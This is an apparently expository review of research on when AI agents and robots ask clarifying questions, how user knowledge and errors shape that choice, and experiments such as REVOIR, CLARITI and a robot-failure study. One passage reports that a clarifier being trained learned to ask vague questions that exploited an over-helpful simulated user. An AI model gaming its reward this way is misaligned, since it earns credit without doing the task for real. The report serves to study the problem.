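In the second step, the prompt tells the answerer model to play a "brilliant laconic user" who replies in one concise sentence. This imaginary user always knows what they meant and never makes a mistake, so the answerer model is at level two. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that a free answer can't make the expected outcome worse if the agent picks the best action from the same set before and after the answer. The proof assumes that replies occur with the probabilities the agent expects, which may not be true of a person who makes mistakes.

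REVOIR also considers whether the user can correct the agent after it acts. Suppose an assistant gives two readings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first answer is final, the expected score is 0.6 for answering now and 0.9 for asking, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct it, the expected score for answering now rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should answer, because it loses 0.1 only when its first answer is wrong instead of every time.

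This works if mistakes are harmless and the user notices them. A correction comes too late once a metal bowl has been microwaved, and users can't correct a mistake they don't notice, as can happen with the *Jungle Book* question.

### How well REVOIR works

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. A language model played the user, and another scored each final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with REIGN, a version of the same program that maximizes information gain, and with ReAct, which prompts the model to reason before each step. Another method, entropy thresholding, asks questions until uncertainty falls below a tuned limit. The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, at the word limits where REVOIR and REIGN scored highest.

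| Method | Score, first answer final | Questions | Score, corrections allowed | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |
| REIGN | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
| Entropy thresholding | 0.522 | 3.9 | 0.541 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| Answer at once | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |

REVOIR adapted best to corrections. With the loosest word limits, it asked 5.6 questions when the first answer was final and 2.6 when the user could correct it. REIGN asked about nine questions in both cases, because it keeps reducing its uncertainty even when this no longer improves the answer.

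The differences in score are small, though. When the first answer was final, ReAct did about as well as REVOIR with a similar number of questions. A version of ReAct that chose among 20 generated responses scored 0.564, but it used more than three times as much text as REVOIR. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR clearly beat the ReAct methods when the first answer was final. REIGN and entropy thresholding came close to REVOIR's score but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

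When allowed to reason, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better without asking anything than every method that asked questions. It tended to list answers for several readings at once, which scored well because length wasn't penalized. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five different productions. This approach wouldn't work for a robot that has to choose which bowl to put in the microwave, because it can't put them all in.

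Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested an inattentive simulated user, who gave a dismissive response such as "Just go with your best guess" in 20% of replies. REVOIR's internal user never does this. REVOIR still had the highest score on both Llama models when the first answer was final, and it held up better than ReAct as the share of dismissive replies rose to 90%. This fits the earlier calculation, since uninformative replies at a constant rate make every question less useful without changing which is best. The test didn't include confident wrong answers.

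The second test, ADAPT, used simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences like using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of those preferences that the result satisfied. In each cell, the first figure is for people whose preferences could appear among the examples or training data, and the second is for new people.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
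|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28% / 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% / 37% | 2.3 / 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained for the task | 44% / 43% | 9.8 / 9.5 |
| Always ask | 52% / 51% | 22.2 / 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 52% / 50% | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 59% / 56% | 2.1 / 2.0 |

REVOIR matched "always ask" with about two questions, which is a strong result, especially as it had to ask them all before it started cooking. But much of this depends on keeping a separate probability for each preference, as these versions of REVOIR do. Without examples, versions that tracked complete sets of preferences scored only 33% to 36%, no better than ReAct, even though they used the same rule for deciding when to ask. The examples also helped, because they showed the model what other people in the test wanted. Better guesses about what people want can matter as much as the rule for choosing questions,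 even if the agent learns nothing about how people answer.

Both tests used language models as simulated users. In a small check on CondAmbigQA, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say they still need to test REVOIR with real users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful mainly because of the question that follows it.

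### Training a model to ask

REVOIR has to simulate many conversations before each decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) instead trains a small model, called the clarifier, to ask informative questions directly. The clarifier monitors an agent that uses software tools to handle shopping and airline requests. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the user a question or stays silent.

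During training, the program knows the user's true goal G. It rewards a question Q and answer A, given the conversation x, by

R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)],

where L is the length of the written goal in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable to the model, and silence earns zero. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange earned −0.05 because it revealed nothing new. Asking how they wanted to pay earned 0.65 because the customer gave a gift card number.

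Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 shopping conversations and tested it on 115 new shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five agent models, the average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and tasks took only 0.3 more steps on average. An untrained clarifier several times larger lowered the average success rate to 23.0%, even though it asked questions roughly twice as often. The airline result is less certain because, with 50 tasks, each one counts for two percentage points.

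Better questions couldn't have helped the weakest agents much more. One of them, Qwen3-8B, succeeded in 17.8% of tasks with the clarifier and 18% when the user explained everything at the start. Allowing more questions raised success from about 15% to over 21%, but success then levelled off or fell, which the researchers attribute to the extra conversation distracting the agent.

The method depends heavily on the answerer, as a problem during training showed. The first, cooperative user simulator revealed the next part of the hidden goal when the clarifier asked a vague question such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", so the clarifier soon learned to ask almost only vague questions. Deng and colleagues replaced this simulator with a stricter one, which replied "No, that's all" to vague questions and gave details only when asked for something specific.

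Both simulated users had the same goals, but the same question drew plenty of information from one and none from the other. The finished clarifier contains no explicit estimate of the person's knowledge or patience. Its behaviour still depends on how the simulated user responded in training, so it may not suit people who answer differently. The final tests used the cooperative simulator again, so they don't measure how well the clarifier works with reticent users.

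### How people decide

People also seem to weigh uncertainty against the drawbacks of their other options. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 participants to choose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu had four or eight drinks. The customer was either equally likely to want an alcoholic or a soft drink, or almost certain to want one kind.

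When there were eight drinks, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When there were four, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, and they were more likely to list everything. Like Gemini, they covered every possibility when doing so took little effort.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available action is, on average, than acting with full knowledge. This equals the value of perfect information. In their model, the right short list scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and the full list scores 1 minus a penalty for its length. They used the participants' choices to estimate this penalty at 0.32 for eight drinks and 0.11 for four.

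If the customer is about equally likely to want either kind of drink, the full list is the best option, with an expected regret of 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. If the bartender is 83% sure which kind the customer wants, as the model estimates for the clearer scenes, a short list is best for the long menu, with a regret of 0.17. For the short menu, the full list is still best and the regret stays at 0.11. Extra certainty therefore lowers regret only for the long menu, where it also changed how often people asked. The model fitted the rate of questions well but missed other patterns, such as a preference for the kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

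The second experiment, with 120 participants, used requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take each action. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there was any uncertainty, but did not rise further with more uncertainty. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, raised them by only about 4 points. The researchers interpret this as a soft threshold, where people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the actions.

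Neither experiment varied how burdensome it was to ask or how much the person asked knew. In every scene, participants could ask the customer or friend who had made the request, and that person presumably knew what they wanted.

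## When the person does not know the answer

A question is answerable by a particular person if they can give a correct answer from what they know or can easily check. Whether a question is answerable therefore depends on who is asked, as with the dairy-free soup that only the cook could identify. One person's knowledge also varies by subject. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, give the example of a computer science PhD student who asks about quantum computing but is a novice in physics.

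### Three reasons for not knowing

Someone may be unable to answer because they never formed a preference. A person who wants soup heated may have no view on which way the bowl's handle should face. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) includes a similar case in its simulated user's instructions. An assistant asks whether the user meant a hardcover or a softcover, and the right reply is "I do not know", because the user's full question doesn't specify either. Preferences can also change during a task. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated programmers on types found in real coding conversations, including the "Mind Changer".

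The person may also lack technical knowledge. If the robot asks, "What temperature can this plastic stand?", they understand the question but can't answer it.

The person may also not understand the question. Someone who can't say whether a bowl is polypropylene could still turn it over and look for a 5 inside a triangle, which marks that plastic. Experts have this problem too. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* quotes an environment and health expert who found a survey question unclear and ticked "low" because the form had no "I don't know" option.

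If the person has no preference, the robot can choose for them. If they lack the knowledge, it needs another source, and if they don't understand the question, it should rephrase it. But in all three cases, the person may reply "I don't know". A robot that asks whether the plastic bowl is microwave-safe and takes this reply to mean "I don't mind" could melt the bowl.

One prompt that Tang and colleagues tested tells the model to ask only if the user can resolve the problem by stating their intent, without needing to know the factual answer.

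### Questions that draw "unknown"

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify-Then-Search*, measured how often search assistants ask questions that a simulated user can't answer. They started with 518 requests based on real queries to Baidu, a Chinese search engine, and removed details such as the period, the place or the criteria. Each test then had four steps:

1. A language model read the shortened request and asked one, two or three questions.
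2. A second model played the user. It had the full request and replied "unknown" if the request didn't contain the answer.
3. A third model rewrote the shortened request using only the user's answers. It left a detail open if the answer was "unknown".
4. A search agent, WebDancer, ran the new request. Its score, from 0 to 100, was the weighted share of facts it recovered from an earlier search on the full request.

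When the seven models could ask only one question, 60% to 70% of their questions got the answer "unknown". For questions purely about location, the figure was 75% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about location in half of all cases and Kimi K2 in only 14%.

Asking one question still raised the average score, from 19.4 to between 22.5 and 26.5. The results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main bottleneck is how little information the questions bring in. Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most "unknown" replies, 70%, but raised the score by 6.4 points, while Qwen3 drew 62% and raised it by only 3.1. When GPT-5.2 asked three questions instead of one, the share of conversations with no usable answer fell from 62% to 19%, but the score stayed at about 26, so some questions that users can answer evidently do little to raise it.

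The "unknown" rates are also a poor guide to how often real people would be unable to answer, because the simulated user has only the information in the full request. Suppose someone searches for how to renew a passport, and the assistant asks which city they live in. A real person could answer at once, but the simulated user would reply "unknown" unless the request mentioned a city. The question would then count as wasted, even if the person's answer would have led to a more useful page.

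Simulated users can also be too helpful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered information and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. *KnowSim* (2026) tries to make simulated users' knowledge more realistic by giving each one only part of the relevant material. Its novices know 10% of the points well and are unaware of half, while its advanced users know 80% well and are at least aware of the rest.

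### Learning what users can usually answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train a model to ask about important things that a typical user would know. Their tasks are issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source software projects. A coding agent succeeds if its changes pass all the project's tests.

The researchers studied 112 vague issues and found six kinds of missing information: the error itself, the expected behaviour, how to implement the change, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and software versions. They then had GPT-5 rewrite complete issues to leave out one to three of these. On 700 rewritten issues, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

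To see which gaps mattered most, the researchers trained models to predict success from the kinds of information present. They calculated Shapley values, which measure how much each kind changes the prediction, averaged over combinations of the others. Error information scored highest at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, expected behaviour at 0.057 and external references at 0.036. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is tentative, but error messages probably help because they often show where the program failed.

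The researchers used the complete issue as a stand-in for what its author knows. A question is answerable if the complete issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. It is unanswerable if neither contains the answer, and redundant if the shortened one already does. They compared answerable and unanswerable questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on 500 issues and found four modest but consistent differences:

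| Answerable questions tend to ask for | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the user can share | The error trace | The order in which internal components run |
| An exact value | The Python version | The best version |
| The smallest useful example | A ten-line script | A description of the whole system |
| Something the user can do | Run the tests and share the output | Predict the effect of restructuring the code |

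As with the number on the bowl, someone who can't explain a fault may still be able to copy out the evidence.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from 3,000 examples and then practised on 1,000 issues, with a reward that averages four scores:

- the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer;
- the share that are neither generic nor repetitive;
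- the share that are answerable;
- the average importance of the information they seek, based on the Shapley values.

If a set of questions scores below one half on either of the first two, it gets zero for everything that follows. Without the redundancy check, the model could get a high answerability score by reading that a build failed with exit code 1 and then asking for the exit code.

The evaluation of CLARITI used 250 issues from other projects and simulated users who took their answers from the complete issue. The table includes two versions of CLARITI trained without one of the scores.

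| Who asks | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI without the importance score | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Nobody, with the complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, mainly because it asked about more useful things. It asked about error information in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. But nearly two-thirds of its questions weren't answerable, about the same share as for GPT-5.

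Removing the answerability score erased almost all of the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to unanswerable questions cluttering the information the agent works from. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano solved more issues with the same 34%. The score may have improved the questions in a way this share doesn't measure.

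CLARITI's answerer model is at level three, so a first-time user and an experienced contributor who write the same issue get the same questions. Its estimate of what they can answer is only as good as its stand-in for their knowledge, the complete issue. For example, one question from GPT-5 nano was whether a spacing fault in a PDF also appeared with other programming languages or in HTML output. It counted as unanswerable because the answer wasn't in the complete issue, although the issue's author could probably have checked.

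### The argument from "I don't know"

A designer might object that the agent doesn't need even this much, because people can say "I don't know". The agent can ask whenever the task is unclear enough and carry on as before if the person can't help. This works only if saying "I don't know" is easy, people say it instead of guessing, and the agent has something safe to do without an answer.

Declining is often not cheap enough. Suppose the kitchen robot is 65% sure about the plastic bowl, so acting has an expected penalty of 4.5. The person knows the answer with probability k and otherwise says "I don't know", which leaves the robot where it started. With the usual penalty of 3 for a question, the expected penalty for asking is

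3 + k × 1 + (1 − k) × 4.5 = 7.5 − 3.5k.

This is less than 4.5 only if k is above about 86%, so the robot needs an estimate of what the person knows, even if the person is perfectly honest. It would not need one if an "I don't know" had no penalty, since asking would then be worthwhile for any k above zero. High stakes nearly remove the need as well. If correcting a wrong choice of bowl carried a penalty of 100, the robot should ask whenever k is above 9%.

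People also often guess. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 people in Germany for their opinion of various organisations, six of which didn't exist. Half saw a "don't know" button, and the others could only skip the question. Without the button, about 85% rated an invented "Environmental Court" and 40% rated a "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation". With it, 63% and about 8% did. On average, the button reduced invented opinions by 35 percentage points, so an agent that offers a choice between two bowls should also offer "not sure". But the button had much less effect when a name sounded plausible, and a household robot's questions usually will.

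These participants had nothing to lose by guessing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether having money at stake makes a difference. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. They declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right and 32% wrong. Without the money, participants declined 32%.

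Other participants in the same experiment could look at an AI model's answer, which was almost always wrong. Even with money at stake, they declined only 8% of the questions and got 76% wrong. The effect was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically. A robot that says "I think you want the plastic one, is that right?" also gives the person an answer, and KnowNo lists its most likely option first. Marcoccia and colleagues studied advice about films, not questions an agent asks about its own task, so the effect on a robot's questions could be smaller. Still, it seems safer for the robot to ask without revealing its guess.

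A designer can't easily correct for guessing with one average rate. *Fictitious issues revisited* found that people more interested in politics gave more opinions on made-up issues, while those who knew more about politics gave fewer. How an agent asks also affects how often people guess. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* compares two medical trials that hid patients' treatments about equally well. In one, 60% of patients said they didn't know which treatment they had received, and in the other, 99% said so. The paper attributes the difference largely to how the researchers asked.

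An honest "I don't know" can also hide useful information. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* points out that people who choose it can often rule out some of the answers. If a robot is choosing between four equally likely bowls and the person knows only that the blue metal one is wrong, saying so would reduce the robot's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.58. The robot could get this information by asking whether the person can rule out any of the bowls.

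Whether the agent has a safe fallback depends on the task. The search assistant can leave the location open, but if the self-driving car's passenger doesn't know which exit to take, the car has to guess with less time left than it had before asking.

### Estimating what someone knows

The alternative is to find out how much the person knows before relying on their answers. Cao and Huang show that a language model can't do this from the wording of a request, since anyone can copy technical terms from a website. When GPT-4o sorted simulated users into five levels of expertise, it was right 16% to 20% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

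Their system, PASSING, first asks an average of 1.2 questions about the topic. With GPT-4o, it then identified the right level for 77% to 87% of simulated users and 69% to 77% of human participants. The participants played assigned roles and had a list of what someone at their level should know, so real users' levels may be harder to identify. Cao and Huang use the estimate to match explanations to the user's level, and haven't tested whether it helps an agent choose clarifying questions.

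PASSING doesn't rely on people to admit what they don't know, which matters if they tend to guess. But if people are honest and the agent has only one thing to ask, the agent would do better to ask directly, since an "I don't know" wastes one question and PASSING uses 1.2 to make its estimate. The estimate saves questions only if it prevents more than 1.2 wasted ones later. It could do so in software work, where about 1.9 of CLARITI's three questions per issue weren't answerable, but even a perfect estimate would save only about 0.7 questions per issue.

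## When the person answers wrongly

A wrong answer can lead the robot to put the metal bowl in the microwave, whereas "I don't know" leaves it as uncertain as before. With the usual penalties of 1 for a right action, 11 for a wrong one and 3 for a question, the robot should ask only if the answer would raise its chance of acting correctly by more than 0.3.

A perfect answerer raises that chance from p to 1, which gives the threshold of 0.7 from Chow's rule. The simulated person in the study by Pathak and Krishna is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. The robot's chance of being right after asking is then 0.80 + 0.15p, since it falls back on its own guess after an unhelpful reply. It should ask if

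0.80 + 0.15p − p > 0.3,

which is true when p is below about 0.59. If the robot's guesses are right 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

The same rule can be written as

threshold = r − c/a.

Here r is the person's reliability, a is the share of replies that contain an answer, and c is the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake. For the simulated person, r is 0.80/0.85 = 0.94, a is 0.85 and c is 0.3. Each percentage point of wrong answers lowers the threshold by one point, while unhelpful replies raise the average penalty for getting an answer. If the person gave wrong answers in place of the unhelpful replies, the threshold would fall to 0.5, and a robot choosing between two bowls would never ask. Under the formula, the robot should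 ask only when the person is more likely to be right than its own guess. With two bowls, it should then follow the person's answer even if it had guessed the other bowl.

Pathak and Krishna also vary the penalty for a question. The threshold is 0.82 when the penalty is 1, 0.59 when it is 3 and 0.24 when it is 6. When the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. The same is true of any penalty above 8, because asking would raise the chance of being right by only 0.8 even for a robot that was certain to guess wrong. A robot choosing between two bowls is right at least half the time without asking, so it should never ask when the penalty is above 3.75.

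These calculations use the same numbers for everybody. An average is enough if people are alike, but it can lead the robot to the wrong choice if they aren't. Suppose Ben is wrong 5% of the time and Ana 40% of the time, and both always reply. If the robot is 60% sure about the bowl, the expected penalty is 5 for acting, 4.5 for asking Ben and 8 for asking Ana. With their average error rate, the expected penalty for asking is 6.25, so the robot would act when it should have asked Ben. If it couldn't know which of them would reply, 6.25 would be the right figure and acting the right choice.

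### Robots that failed and had to choose

Pathak and Krishna tested whether vision-language models ask when they should according to the threshold. They simulated a robot arm that picks up an object and carries it somewhere, and deliberately caused its failures so that they knew the reason for each one. In grasp failures, the object slipped because the grip was weak or the object was heavy or slippery. In detection failures, the robot couldn't find the object because it was hidden, missing or badly lit, or because the instruction used a name the robot didn't know. In placement failures, the container was closed, full or out of reach.

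Before testing the models, they checked which sensors revealed the cause. They trained small classifiers on 2,000 failures of each kind and tested whether the results held up from new camera angles. They also scrambled the labels to check that accuracy fell to chance.

| Failure | Sensor | Accuracy | Accuracy from new camera angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Camera | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Grasp | Camera | 0.55 | 0.51 |
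| Grasp | Force and gripper sensors | 0.99 | – |
| Placement | Camera | 0.998 | 0.61 |

The placement classifier had mostly learned where the container appeared in the picture, because one of the causes of failure moved it. Pathak and Krishna therefore left placement failures out of their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their own design produced part of the difference between the other two kinds of failure, since their simulator doesn't draw weight, friction or grip strength.

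They then gave six open vision-language models a list of possible causes and eight images from each of 35 grasp failures and 36 detection failures. On grasp failures, no model did better than always naming the most common cause, which was right 40% of the time. Pathak and Krishna say the same of detection failures, but when the models had to pick a cause, two of them were right 39% and 42% of the time, compared with 31% for the most common cause. They led by only three or four failures, which may be chance.

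The models' stated confidence did not help decide when to ask. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 for every grasp failure, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Qwen2.5-VL chose that answer for 100% of grasp failures when it was listed last, but for only 3% to 6% when it was listed first. The only useful signal was Pixtral's internal probabilities, which captured 56% of the benefit of asking only about the failures the model would get wrong.

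Pathak and Krishna therefore measured each model's accuracy on separate failures and used that accuracy as p. The two models they studied most closely were right about 32% of the time on grasp failures, so asking was worthwhile up to a cost of about 5.3. The models should have asked at costs of 1 and 3 and acted at costs of 6 and 10.

None of the six models adjusted to the cost in this way. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked about every grasp failure, whether the prompt gave the cost of a question as 1 or 10. InternVL3's rate fell only from 97% to 77%, and Llama-3.2 asked in 19% to 29% of cases throughout. Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% or 89% of cases depending on how the prompt described the decision, but the cost made little difference. At a cost of 10, Qwen2.5-VL's average penalty on grasp failures was 4.6 to 6.3 higher than if it had followed the rule. The models are fairly small,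 with 7 to 16 billion parameters, and Pathak and Krishna did not test the strongest available ones.

For some failures, the robot could read its force sensors instead of asking a person. When the models received a ten-line text summary of the force data, four of the six beat the 40% baseline on grasp failures, with accuracies of 0.46 to 0.54. If reading the sensors carries a penalty of 0.5 and asking a question carries a penalty of 6 or more, four of the models should read the sensors first. Llama-3.2 does well with the text alone but loses the benefit when it also receives the images, and Cosmos-Reason2 can't use the text at all.

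### What happens to the answer

One question still made a large difference. The four models for which Pathak and Krishna report the results of asking chose the right cause in 70% to 81% of cases after a reply, close to the simulated person's 80%. A model that followed every clear answer and guessed with its usual accuracy of about 32% after the unhelpful ones would have reached about 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.32 = 0.85. So even here, the models did not make full use of the answers.

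They lost more when the person used ordinary words. In the main test, correct answers closely matched the options on the model's list, such as "that one is heavier than it looks". Pathak and Krishna replaced these with remarks that only implied the cause, such as that the arm was trembling, or with a bystander's description of the scene. The new answers contained the same information, and the simulated person was right just as often.

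| Model | Matches the list | Implies the cause | Describes the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

After the person replied that only half of the object was visible, one model inferred that the instruction had used a name the robot didn't recognize. It seems to have matched words in the reply to words in the options without working out what the person meant.

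The drop is large enough to change whether the model should ask. Suppose a model is right 32% of the time without asking. If a question raises that to 79%, the gain is 0.47, and asking is worthwhile at a cost of 3. If a question raises it only to 54%, the gain is 0.22, and the model should act without asking, even though the person knows just as much in both cases. Reliability therefore depends on the model as well as the person, and a designer who measures only how often people are right will overestimate it.

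Speech adds another source of error. IEEE Spectrum's *Robot Knows the Right Question to Ask When It's Confused* describes trials with a robot that fetched objects and sometimes heard "yes" as "hand". Asking more questions led to more misunderstandings. A household robot could misunderstand even someone who always knows the answer.

### Asking the same person again

The usual remedy for a noisy sensor is to take more readings. If a sensor tells plastic from metal correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of five about 94%.

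A person's errors usually aren't independent when a question is repeated. Suppose Ana tells the robot to heat the metal bowl because she misremembers which bowl has her soup in it. She will probably give the same answer if the robot asks again. If she is wrong 20% of the time, and three-quarters of her errors come from mistaken beliefs like this, repeating the question can't raise her accuracy above 85%, because it corrects only slips, such as saying "metal" when she meant "plastic".

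The greater danger is that the robot becomes too confident. If it starts with no preference between the bowls, hears "metal" three times and treats the answers as independent, it will be 98% sure. The true probability in this example is about 85%, so with a threshold of 90% the robot would go ahead when it should still be unsure.

Pathak and Krishna's simulated person is even more consistent, because their program draws only one reply for each failure, so repeating the question would get the same reply. The robot would do better to look inside the bowls or ask Ana what she wants to eat. It could also ask Ben, but this helps only if he hasn't made the same mistake. If Ana told him where the soup was, his answer adds very little.

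### Wording the question

How a robot asks can also affect whether people answer correctly. The models in Pathak and Krishna's study asked narrow questions. The two models that the researchers examined most closely never asked what had gone wrong, and mostly asked the person to confirm a cause the model already favoured. This didn't affect the answers in the study because the simulated person's replies didn't depend on the wording. Real people might agree too readily, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that people who could see an AI model's answer rarely admitted that they didn't know.

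Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009) studied this effect for robots in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*. In *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, Rosenthal and Dey (2010) identified five features that such questions often include: the agent's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of detail in that context, the agent's predicted answer, and a request for feedback. They tested these features with people labelling their own activities and with people sorting a stranger's emails or judging when a stranger could be interrupted. The second group is closer to a flatmate who has to help with someone else's task.

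*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post, describes two later experiments in which people with limited time could help a robot or ignore it. One of the robots led people through a building and sometimes needed help to find a room. People took more care over their answers if the robot expressed uncertainty, even though they didn't seem to notice that it had. The robot also had to put its question in context to get a correct answer. In both experiments, the same combination of information gave the most accurate answers, better than those from a combination chosen by experts in human–robot interaction. Testing the wording on people therefore seems safer than relying on a designer's judgement.

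In the kitchen, "Which bowl?" gives less context than "I'm about to heat your soup and I can see a plastic bowl and a metal one. Which should I use?" Adding the robot's guess is riskier, because people may simply agree with it.

A designer can make these improvements without knowing anything about the individuals who will answer. If better wording reduced unhelpful replies from 15% to 8% and wrong ones from 5% to 2%, the threshold would rise from 0.59 to 0.65, so the robot should ask slightly more often. The designer would need to measure the new rates on a sample of people, but the robot could use the same question and threshold for everyone.

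### Choosing whom to ask

The robot can't decide whether to ask Ana or Ben from wording or from its uncertainty about the task, which is the same whoever is in the kitchen. If both always reply and a mistake adds a penalty of 10, the expected penalty from mistakes is 3.5 lower with Ben, who is 95% reliable, than with Ana, who is 60% reliable. The robot should therefore ask Ben unless the penalty for interrupting him is at least 3.5 higher than for interrupting her. If a mistake added a penalty of 100, the difference would be 35, and the robot should ask Ben in almost any circumstances.

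The choice is less obvious if the robot also needs to learn how strongly people prefer one option. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a system that learns from comparisons and knows each teacher's rationality parameter β in advance. As in Freedman and colleagues' formula, a higher β means fewer mistakes.

The system describes each option by a list of features and tries to learn how much weight people give to each one. It starts with a probability for every possible set of weights and repeats these steps:

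1. It picks two options at random.
2. For each teacher, it works out how inaccurate its estimate of the weights would be, on average, after hearing that teacher's answer.
3. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

A less rational teacher can be more informative, depending on what the robot doesn't know. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether plastic is one unit of utility better or worse than metal. A teacher who never makes mistakes gives it a full bit of information, while a teacher with β = 1 gives it only 0.16 bits. Now suppose the robot knows that plastic is better, but not whether by one unit or three. The perfect teacher says "plastic" in both cases, so the robot learns nothing. The teacher with β = 1 says "metal" about 27% of the time if the difference is one unit, but only 5% if it is three. Hearing "metal" would therefore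 raise the probability of the smaller difference from 50% to 85%.

Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated teachers, whose rationality β ranged from 0 to 4. The teachers compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans, and the system asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Choosing teachers by expected error gave more accurate estimates than choosing them at random or always asking the most rational one. The system tended to choose highly rational teachers early on, when it was learning which features people liked, and less rational ones later, when it was learning how much people liked those features.

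They also prove that the system's beliefs converge on the true weights after enough random questions to teachers whose β is positive and finite. The proof assumes each answer is an independent draw from the formula, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps making the same mistake. The benefit of less rational teachers also depends on the formula. If Ana chose the wrong bowl 20% of the time because she wasn't paying attention, the robot couldn't learn from her mistakes how close the options were. When someone has asked for a particular bowl, the robot needs to know which one they meant rather than how strongly they prefer it, so it should usually ask the more reliable person.

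### Deciding when to ask as well

Barnett and colleagues' system only learns, while the agent in Freedman and colleagues' Hidden Utility Bandit also chooses between asking and acting. At each step, the agent can ask a teacher to compare two random items or choose one of several actions, called arms. Each arm produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities. The agent sees which item it gets, but not how valuable it is. It tries to maximize the total value of the items minus the penalties for its questions, with later steps counting for less.

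Their method, active teacher selection, keeps a probability for each combination of item values and arm probabilities. It simulates possible sequences of actions, questions and answers, then takes the step with the best expected total. It can ask a question because the answer will improve many later actions, unlike a rule that looks only one question ahead.

One of their examples is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Papers about applications are worth 8 to the student, papers about benchmarks 5 and papers about theory 1. At one conference, 80% of papers are about applications and 20% about theory, for an average value of 6.6. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The system therefore needs to learn how much better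 application papers are than benchmark papers.

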